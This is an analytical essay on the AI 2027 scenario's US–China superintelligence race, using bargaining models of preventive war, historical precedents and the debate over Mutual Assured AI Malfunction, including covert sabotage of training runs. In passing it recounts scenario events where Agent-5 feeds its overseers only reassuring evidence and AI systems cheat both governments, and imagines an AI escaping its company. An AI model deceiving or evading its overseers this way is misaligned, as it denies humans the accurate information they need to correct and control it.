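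In his Astral Codex Ten notes on AI 2027, co-author Scott Alexander gives his own opinion, not the team's, that the run-up to superintelligence could be very dangerous. If everyone expects America to reach superintelligence three months before China, Beijing may have to decide whether to "lie down and die, versus do something dramatic", such as launch a missile strike on American data centers. He compares this to the first nuclear weapons, when a country that expected its rival to have the only bombs next year could either give in or try to wreck the rival's program. In the best case, he thinks, the danger leads to a deal.

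### Why two governments can both prefer a deal and still fight

Political scientists' standard explanation for wars of this kind comes from Fearon (1995), *Rationalist explanations for war*. Fearon argued that because war is costly and risky, under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. He found essentially two reasons why they sometimes fail to reach it. Each government may have private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or the two may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem.

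The commitment problem arises when power is shifting. The rising state would like to placate its rival with promises about the future, but no court or police force can make it keep them once it is stronger. The declining state knows this, so it may fight while it still has a chance of winning.

Better information doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which became more willing to fight as it learned what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler. In AI 2027, China's last spy report could have had a similar effect, because it replaced a vague fear about American AI with a fairly precise one.

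### When attacking now pays

A simple model shows how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose China and the United States are dividing something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over the world after superintelligence. If they fight, the winner takes all of it forever, minus a fraction d that the war destroys, and the loser gets nothing. China wins with probability p if it fights now and p′ if it fights after the American lead has grown. A payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, so getting 1 in every period is worth 1/(1−δ) today.

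Attacking now is therefore worth

p(1−d)/(1−δ).

If China waits, the most the United States can give it in the present period is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the United States has to offer only enough to keep China from fighting, which is p′(1−d) per period. Waiting is then worth

1 + δp′(1−d)/(1−δ).

Setting the first expression above the second and multiplying both by (1−δ) gives the condition for war:

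(1−d)(p−δp′) > 1−δ.

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.3, and China's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the left side is 0.287 and the right side is 0.1, so China is better off going to war. If the war destroys 80% of the prize instead of 30%, the left side falls to 0.082 and China is better off not fighting.

Powell's own condition is harder to meet. In his model, the declining state makes the later offers. The United States accepts anything that matches what it could win by fighting, (1−p′)(1−d), and China keeps the rest. War then requires

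(1−d)(p+δ(1−p′)) > 1.

With d = 0.3 and the other numbers unchanged, the left side is 0.917, so there is no war. The two conditions differ only in which country later benefits from avoiding the destruction of war. With a prize of 100 per period, the United States could get 63 by fighting after the shift, so it can credibly leave China as much as 37. If it can dictate terms, it leaves China 7.

The table gives the average value of each choice to China, out of 100 per period. The third column covers a case closer to AI 2027, in which Washington concedes nothing now, China keeps half of the prize for one more period, and the United States dictates terms afterward.

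| Share of the prize that war destroys | Attack now | Wait: no concession now, US dictates later | Wait: US concedes everything now, dictates later | Wait: US concedes everything now, China makes the later offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.0 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 43.3 |
| 80% | 10.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 83.8 |

If the United States refuses to bargain, China does better by attacking as long as war destroys less than 88% of the prize. That threshold falls to 76% if the United States concedes everything for one period, and to 24% under Powell's condition. The President in AI 2027 rejects every Chinese offer, which in this model makes an attack much more attractive than it needs to be.

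The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A δ of 0.9 is low if a period lasts about three months, the time between the hawks' arguments in August and the refused treaty in November. A government that cares about the next decade would barely discount a payoff three months away, and one quarter of concessions could hardly make up for everything it would lose afterward. With a δ of 0.98 and dictated terms, war is the better choice unless it destroys about 95% of the prize.

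The assumption most favorable to war is that China has an even chance of winning. Winning here means stopping the American lead from becoming decisive, not conquering the United States. With d = 0.3 and dictated terms, China needs at least a 23% chance of success. Its chance may be lower than that by the autumn of 2027, when Chinese hackers can barely slow OpenBrain and a blockade of Taiwan would leave American data centers running. China's leaders may be desperate enough to attack but have no attack that would work, which explains their passivity better than anything in AI 2027 does.

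### What nuclear weapons and superintelligence change

Nuclear weapons raise d, since a war between the United States and China could destroy most of what they are fighting over. But the model understates this deterrent. Suppose a conventional war would destroy 30% of the prize and a nuclear war all of it. With dictated terms, the formula favors a Chinese attack as long as the chance of nuclear war is below about 65%. No sensible government would accept that risk. The threshold is so high because the formula assigns China zero both for losing the race and for being annihilated. A General Secretary ousted in an American-backed coup would still leave behind a living country, so he has much more to lose from a nuclear war than the model allows.

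The General Secretary's interests may differ from China's, however. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the whole country if winning would improve the faction's chances of staying in power. In AI 2027, the General Secretary has this motive because he fears regime change, but the motive is weaker if he also thinks that losing a war would bring down the Party.

Nuclear weapons also limit how far p′ can fall. As long as China can destroy American cities in retaliation, even a superintelligent opponent has to be careful about forcing regime change on it. With d = 0.3 and dictated terms, attacking is no longer worthwhile for China if it expects p′ to be at least 40% after the shift. The American lead is decisive only if it threatens China's nuclear deterrent or provides a way around it.

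In AI 2027, officials worry in August 2027 that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, but in the race ending the new drones and missile interceptors appear only in 2028 and 2029. Even if a superintelligence designs these weapons in a day, building them takes time. China's military position would therefore collapse later than its position in AI research, and its leaders might still have a usable deterrent after superintelligence arrives. Hacking could shorten this delay, because an AI wouldn't need new factories to break into China's command systems.

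Such an AI would create a second danger by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. Powell treats this as another version of the commitment problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack. If war would destroy 30% of what the two sides are fighting over and both are patient, bargaining breaks down when a state's chance of winning is at least 43 percentage points higher if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. Few conventional attacks offer that large an advantage, but it might come from the kind of attack American officials imagine in AI 2027, which would leave the other side blind and defenseless.

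### Attacks that governments considered and attacks they made

The early history of nuclear weapons complicates Alexander's analogy. From 1945 to 1949 the Soviet Union was in the position he describes, facing a rival with the only atomic bombs. It built its own bomb, with help from spies, rather than surrender or attack the American program. The United States didn't use its monopoly to end the contest either, although, as Alexander notes, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to. The Soviet Union could wait partly because the early American arsenal was small and the Red Army was strong in Europe, which made the American lead less decisive than it sounds.

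The American government later considered preventive war more than once. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent expense of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Eisenhower's concern differed from the one in the model above because he expected deterrence to work but feared the cost of maintaining it forever.

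The debate of 1963–64 over China's nuclear program is a closer test. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

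Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack in 1964. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance in Asia only modestly and thought China would use its new weapons cautiously. He also thought an attack would do serious political damage and China could rebuild. In September, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. They left open the possibility of hitting the nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

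The model fits this decision fairly well. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and would remain far stronger than China for decades, so it expected only a small loss of power. If a patient state expects its chance of winning to fall by ten percentage points, war meets Powell's condition only if it would destroy less than about 9% of the prize. American planners also couldn't be sure an attack would succeed. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood part of the program they were thinking of bombing.

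In June 2025, by contrast, Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear program of a rival, Iran. Israel began bombing nuclear sites, air defenses, commanders and scientists on June 13. On June 22, American bombers and a submarine struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire began on June 24.

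Israel had good reasons to attack at that moment. It had already weakened Iran's air defenses and Iran's ally Hezbollah, which reduced the losses it could expect from fighting, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A future Iranian bomb would have made the same attack far riskier. The United States was negotiating with Iran, and another round of talks was due two days after the bombing started. Israel's government had long argued that an agreement letting Iran keep enriching uranium would only postpone a bomb. This is an example of the commitment problem, because Israel did not trust Iran to keep a promise once Iran was stronger.

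The benefits of the strikes were uncertain. American intelligence estimated early on that they had delayed Iran's program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade, and international inspectors could not account for it. A delay of months would matter much more in AI 2027, where the American lead is only two or three months.

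Both cases involve a stronger state deciding whether to attack a weaker one that was catching up. In AI 2027, China is weaker and falling further behind, and the country it would attack has a large nuclear arsenal. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a closer match because Japan was also the weaker state and expected its position to get worse. An American embargo had left it short of oil. Japan lost to a country with a much larger economy, so the precedent shows that a weaker state may gamble, but gives other governments little reason to copy it.

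Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts large and rapid enough to provoke preventive war are exceedingly rare. Economies grow over decades, which gives declining states time to adjust and bargain. An intelligence explosion that takes a few months, like the one in AI 2027, would be an exception, so the danger depends heavily on whether one happens and whether governments expect it.

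### Whether Beijing would believe in a decisive lead

A real Chinese government may never reach that conclusion. China's national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected a machine to decide the world's future in 2027 would probably have different priorities. Some Chinese executives do expect superintelligence, however. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the ultimate goal of AI development.

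Doubt about whether the American lead will become decisive reduces the risk of war but may not remove it. Suppose China's leaders think the lead might become decisive, which would cut their odds of winning from 50% to 10%, and that their odds would otherwise stay the same. With dictated terms and a war that destroys 30% of the prize, attacking is the better choice if they put the chance of a decisive lead above 26%. If the war destroys 60% of the prize, that threshold rises to 56%, and if it destroys 75%, they need to be almost certain.

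Chinese leaders would learn more by waiting, but a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage the later it came. By the time skeptics in Beijing changed their minds, a successful attack might have become very difficult. The peace could therefore hold without anyone showing much restraint.

In a detailed critique of AI 2027, SE Gyges objects to the whole picture of an arms race. Gyges thinks the rivalry with China drives so much of the plot that readers will take it as a warning about losing to China rather than about unsafe AI. Safety and American victory become almost the same goal in the story, and Gyges suspects that this reflects OpenAI's outlook, since Kokotajlo used to work there. Gyges also names claims that would challenge the scenario more deeply, such as that nobody can predict the pace of AI progress or that computing power doesn't decide who wins.

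If either claim is right, neither government could know in 2027 that it was about to lose, and the case for striking first would mostly disappear. The criticism is weaker against the story's own logic. The scenario's Chinese AI is also misaligned, so an American defeat in the race would not be safer, and a Chinese victory would not save China. But a mistaken belief in a decisive lead could still be dangerous if officials acted on it, because two governments that shared the belief would face the same commitment problem as if it were true.

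Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read AI 2027. When the interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

### Whether the refused treaty could have worked

A treaty that let the United States build superintelligence if it promised not to misuse it would do little for China, because Washington could break the promise at any time. A pause is more credible because it stops the shift in power. China wouldn't have to rely on American self-restraint later, provided that it could verify the pause.

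According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, American diplomats consider an AI arms control agreement in August 2027. Large data centers are hard to hide, and nuclear arms treaties offer a starting point, but monitoring AI would bring new technical problems. The greatest is the pace of research. OpenBrain's runs at about 50 times normal speed, so a month of cheating would produce about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. Occasional inspections would not be enough, and the two governments might have to shut down most of their AI chips and let each other monitor the data centers' electricity use continuously.

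China would also have to give Washington a reason to sign. If war destroys 30% of the prize in the model, refusing all concessions is worth about 89 out of 100 to the United States when China does nothing and 35 when China attacks. The President would therefore prefer an equal split only if he thought a refusal would lead to an attack more than 72% of the time. If he had to give China only 35, the least it would accept instead of fighting, the threshold would be 44%. AI 2027's China asks for a treaty without making an attack seem likely, so refusing makes sense for Washington. China could try to change that by threatening sabotage, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), or by pressuring Taiwan.

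Fear of the AI itself could give the President a stronger reason to share power than any Chinese threat. If he believed there was a 50% chance that superintelligence would escape human control and leave the United States with nothing, racing would be worth about 47 to him, and he would prefer an equal split even if racing carried no risk of war. By November 2027, the General Secretary is frightened of misaligned AI and most Americans support negotiations. But Agent-5 ensures that the committee overseeing OpenBrain sees reassuring evidence and nothing alarming. The treaty fails partly because US leaders are much less worried about misalignment than Chinese leaders are.

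Concessions can create another problem, because computing power is a source of strength. If Washington handed over advanced chips in exchange for peace, China could use them to catch up and then ask for more. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which this doesn't lead to war as long as each concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when one step causes a large jump in power. This suggests a treaty in stages, with both sides shutting down a few data centers at a time and checking before they continue. This would have been much easier to start in 2026 than in November 2027, with superintelligence a month away.

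Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe a treaty enforced by AI. The two countries jointly design a new AI that is loyal to the agreement and gradually replace their old systems with it, while each monitors the other's progress. A country that cheated when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already obeyed the treaty. Hiding a few data centers would also be dangerous, because the country's own AI would look for them.

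This would solve the commitment problem, but it depends on engineers knowing how to make a superintelligence loyal to a treaty, and AI 2027 says that nobody can do this today. In the race ending, the AI systems use the same procedure to cheat both governments. Alexander considers a simpler invention, a lie detector that leaders could use on each other during negotiations. But he thinks officials could get around it by lying to their own president about the real plan and then sending him to take the test.

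### The US–China dialogue of 2026

In the real world, the two governments began talking about AI before either was close to asking for a pause. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks. Five days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

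Talk of "superintelligence" is weak evidence of what either government expects. President Trump and his officials use the word for AI in general, so a Chinese official who agrees to discuss it hasn't necessarily accepted that machines will soon outperform people at everything.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and were setting up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But before leaving for China, he also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports.

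Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua was less specific, reporting that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement goes further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

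The incident channel could prevent some accidental wars. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials concluded that the attack was deliberate. Shared testing methods might eventually help inspectors verify a treaty. But neither measure limits how far one country can get ahead. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

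## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it

In AI 2027, China asks the US for a treaty but gives it no reason to fear refusing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, a month before the scenario, describes an AI race in which both powers have such a reason. It argues that a country making a bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project before it nears completion. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

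The argument is that a lagging country will act before its rival's AI project succeeds, because two possible outcomes threaten its survival. The rival might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. If the rival kept control, it could use the superintelligence to design weapons that overpower other states, such as sensors that reveal hidden submarines or defenses that stop nuclear missiles.

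### The steps from spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with quiet measures and move to more violent ones only if the quiet ones fail. AI 2027 includes measures from almost every stage of this escalation.

| Step | Examples | Closest event in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Both countries have spies in the other's leading project |
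| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants | The United States attacks DeepCent in retaliation |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on data centers or their power plants | The Pentagon draws up a plan in August 2027 |
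| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Both sides move forces around Taiwan |

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that missiles would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur who corrupts data or tampers with the software that handles faulty chips can pass the damage off as bad luck. The paper also claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI powers. It argues that MAIM needs no treaty, because spying and sabotage are fairly easy and each government only has to recognize how exposed its project is.

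"Superintelligence Strategy" also recommends ways to make the standoff safer. Each power should explain in advance how it would escalate, build its data centers far from cities, and let the other inspect them. Neither should fortify its data centers, so that both remain vulnerable to sabotage, just as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting missile defenses. The standoff is meant to last only until better inspection methods can replace it.

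AI 2027 depicts sabotage but not deterrence. The United States attacks China's AI project in February 2027 to punish a theft that has already happened, and nobody has told China beforehand what would provoke an attack. The target is also the country that is behind, whereas MAIM is mainly about what a lagging country would do to the leader. China makes no threat against OpenBrain until the slowdown ending, and its threats there are vague.

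*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a plan much like the President's in AI 2027's slowdown ending. In the paper's example, the US government uses the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a guarded compound in the desert. The paper predicts that China would not wait for the result, and that such a plan would typically lead to extreme escalation. In AI 2027, the President uses the same law to give OpenBrain half of the world's compute, and China responds with hacking and talk of war.

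### What the threat would need to work

MAIM can deter only if each side can see how far the other's AI project has progressed and knows roughly what would trigger an attack. The threat must also be credible, and the attack must cause a lasting delay. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher writing in a personal capacity, applies a longer list of criteria in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* and finds that MAIM fails many of them.

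**Seeing the rival's progress.** China starts out very well informed about OpenBrain, where its spies have worked for years. American wiretaps expose the last of them in August 2027, three months after the United States loses its own last source inside DeepCent. Both governments therefore lose their best information about the other's progress just before the months that matter most. Satellite images still show buildings, but they can't show the improvements in algorithms that speed up OpenBrain that autumn.

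Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), saw this danger soon after the MAIM proposal appeared and described it in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes the commentary to warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least gives governments a reason to accept inspections.

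Abecassis thinks this is circular. A government needs evidence to justify sabotage, but under MAIM that evidence comes from inspections, which it can get only by threatening sabotage. It could threaten something other than the AI project to get inspectors in, but that is much closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists without MAIM, but their reply doesn't explain how a government would get the first inspection.

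In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a filmmaker and technology investor, argues that reliable verification is nearly impossible because a country can hide or falsify software and training data, and that inspectors would have strong incentives to spy. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry about spying. They suggest having AI inspectors examine the code on site and report only whether the project is breaking the rules, though they admit this is speculative.

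The incentives in AI 2027 reduce visibility further. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, because rivals need to be able to see inside them. By that logic, the White House made war more likely when it caught the last Chinese spy. It is hard to imagine any president accepting that reasoning.

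Rivals would have to agree on what triggers sabotage. Hendrycks's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches this point so gradually that it is hard to say which month it happens. In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding, and research runs at four times normal speed. By June most of OpenBrain's staff can't contribute usefully, yet removing them all would still halve the pace. AI 2027 dates the first AI that surpasses people at all AI research to August, and in September the humans can barely follow the work.

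China could object to any of these steps, but none is a sudden break. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem" and contrast it with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without an exact line. Courts enforce laws with vague words such as "reasonable", and a state can show its limits by starting with small attacks.

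This answer works better in a slow race. Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. AI 2027 allows about four months, from August to December. If China spent a month on covert sabotage, another on open cyberattacks and a third on threats, it would not launch a missile until mid-November.

Any red line China set would soon apply to China as well. In August DeepCent's research runs at ten times normal speed, as OpenBrain's did in June. China could not plausibly threaten to attack OpenBrain for automating research while DeepCent was about to do the same, unless China was ready to stop too. Delaney thinks a government frightened enough to sabotage its rival would probably be ready to stop its own project.

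Cyberattacks may not delay a rival's AI project for long. Abecassis notes that if a saboteur corrupts a training run, developers can go back to a saved copy, and they can switch off the power before malicious software reaches every chip. He has also watched tabletop exercises based on AI 2027 and a similar game, *Superintelligence Rising*, in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged and slowed each other. He had not yet seen hacking or even missile strikes stop AI development altogether, but he warns that his sample is small.

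AI 2027's own numbers are even less encouraging for China. In Dean's security forecast, Chinese sabotage slows OpenBrain by at most 5%, which would add about six days to the four months between August and December. To add six months, China would have to cut OpenBrain's speed by 60%. Even if China could match the 40% slowdown that the United States inflicts on DeepCent by December, it would add less than three months.

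Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. They argue that the rival has to spend money and effort protecting itself, and that if it keeps going despite repeated warnings, other states learn how dangerous its intentions are. AI 2027 supports the first point, since China leaves some of its chips out of the DeepCent project for fear of American hackers. But China is already behind, so this widens the American lead instead of making the race more stable.

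Rehman and his co-authors argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a racing country, because it would lose its AI program whether it stopped or was attacked. This is persuasive if the country gets nothing for stopping, but if its rival stops too, it no longer has to fear the rival's AI. A threat of sabotage therefore needs to come with an offer. In November 2027 the General Secretary makes an offer without a threat. The Americans have a strike plan but refuse to make a deal.

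The United States could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals to argue that vague threats work, since no rival has brought down the US power grid. But this example supports the critics at least as much, because if the fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the power grid, it might protect OpenBrain's data centers as well.

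Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that most are missing or doubtful in MAIM. For instance, attackers may be hard to identify, and a country may be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because a state sabotages a project to stop it rather than to avenge an earlier attack. This answers the objections about retaliation, but it means that MAIM depends on the first attack succeeding. Mazarr adds that the Cold War didn't become a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy.

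There is little sign that MAIM is already the default. Abecassis asks why governments aren't visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects today, beyond export controls. Covert sabotage could explain part of this, but a threat can't deter a rival that hasn't heard it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, reported that neither government seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and according to most reports, Chinese experts expected a long, gradual competition.

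### Delaney's estimate of the odds

In his IAPS paper, Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims and puts a probability on each. He assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging.

He is about 70% confident that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. A small American lead could grow quickly once AI does the research, and Chinese spies would probably notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can become superintelligent. A superintelligence might also fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would be a powerful deterrent.

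If China does expect this, Delaney thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would act, counting only attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Governments take great risks to keep their sovereignty, and China could not trust an American promise of restraint. But it might fear a war, or hope to stay close behind the United States by copying. If China does act, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning the race, but hawks might prevail, or AI development might survive the attacks.

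Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is his estimate that MAIM describes what will happen. The other outcomes follow from the same figures.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays American AI and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
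| China delays American AI and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his own definition, though, that delay happens in both of the last two rows, which add up to 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. His method also miscounts threats that succeed immediately. If Washington was so afraid of sabotage that it never raced, China would have no reason to attack, and the method would count this as a failure even though it is the best possible result for MAIM.

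In AI 2027, the first claim is true by the autumn of 2027, because the General Secretary already fears regime change by the United States. Given that, by Delaney's figures, there is a 40% chance that China doesn't delay American AI by six months, a 36% chance that it does and Washington backs down, and a 24% chance that it does and Washington refuses to back down. The scenario's peace matches the first outcome, which is the most likely of the three but still has less than a 50% chance.

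Delaney's figures are general, but AI 2027 gives reasons to lower two of them. Chinese hackers can barely slow OpenBrain, so the chance of a six-month delay is below 60%. The President refuses a pause because he is winning, so the chance that he backs down is also below 60%. The first adjustment makes the lack of Chinese sabotage more believable, and the second makes any effective sabotage more dangerous. Delaney also notes that attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

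### Missile strikes on data centers

Delaying a project by six months would probably require physical attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that no country can now defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it and adding chips later would also be difficult.

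Mazarr considers the threat hollow because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The two sides of this debate count different targets. Only a few sites may train the most advanced models, but many others contain chips that could take over the work.

In March 2027 OpenBrain uses three huge data centers to produce training data and two more to update Agent-2. If China destroyed all the chips OpenBrain has in August, which make up 20% of the world's compute, other American companies would still have another 50%. The President's plan would transfer about 30% of the world's compute from those companies to OpenBrain. If its researchers and model weights survived, OpenBrain could end up with one and a half times the compute it had lost.

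Even without the other companies' data centers, American chip purchases would make up the loss in a little under four months at Dean's average growth rate, assuming companies could find buildings and power for the chips. China would therefore have to attack most of the American AI industry rather than just one company.

China's project is far more exposed. Concentrating compute in the CDZ makes it easier to defend against hackers but also makes the zone a much better target for missiles. Losing the CDZ in August 2027 would deprive DeepCent of at least 60% of its computing power, and AI 2027 forecasts that the zone's share of Chinese AI compute will reach 70% by December. China would need about seven months of new chips to replace the loss, or longer if the tighter export controls worked, and it has no comparable group of companies whose data centers it could take.

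The Pentagon's strike plan is therefore militarily stronger than anything China could try against OpenBrain, but carrying it out would be extremely dangerous. A strike on the CDZ could kill many of China's best scientists and damage a nuclear reactor at the site. Chinese commanders would have to decide within minutes whether the attack was also aimed at their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centers in remote places partly to avoid such dangers.

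It's hard to see when the President would use the plan. He asks for it in case the American lead is threatened, but in August OpenBrain is ahead and its lead is growing. The plan would be most tempting in December in the slowdown ending, when the two sides' AIs are roughly equal. But by then he has safer ways to get ahead, because he has effective cyberattacks and five times DeepCent's compute. AI 2027 also doesn't say whether China knows about the plan, which can't deter China if it's secret. If Washington revealed it as a warning, China might spread its chips among more sites, but it might also prepare to strike first.

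China can't easily fire missiles at the United States, because Washington might mistake them for nuclear ones. Delaney's alternatives include paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage the power supply, and assassinating leading researchers. At the extreme, he thinks a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could destroy enough electronics to set AI back by years. That would be a nuclear attack on the whole country, so the conflict could hardly stay limited to data centers.

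### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026

Recent attacks provide some evidence of how exposed data centers are. On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's cloud computing sites in the Persian Gulf. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone landing nearby damaged another in Bahrain (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*).

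The drones damaged buildings and interrupted their power. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's UAE region went offline, which disrupted banking and payments. Iran hit Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain several times during the war, and Amazon expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). The US military runs an unclassified version of the AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud but didn't disclose any effect on its operations (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*).

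These attacks support Hendrycks on one point. Iran is much weaker than China, yet it shut down large data centers with drones, and the repairs would have taken up much of the time between the theft of Agent-2 and superintelligence in AI 2027. But the attacks are poor evidence that MAIM deters anyone, because Iran was already at war, was not trying to stop an AI project, and hit sites within easy reach in countries without nuclear weapons.

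They do suggest an option that neither AI 2027 nor MAIM's list of steps includes. China could attack American-owned data centers in a third country, which would be less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation than striking the United States. The attack would do little to hinder OpenBrain unless the company did important work there, but it would show that China was serious.

### Protecting AI projects instead of leaving them exposed

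RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that reverse MAIM's advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough that an attack would not be worthwhile, and preparing defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects, while both countries disperse and harden them.

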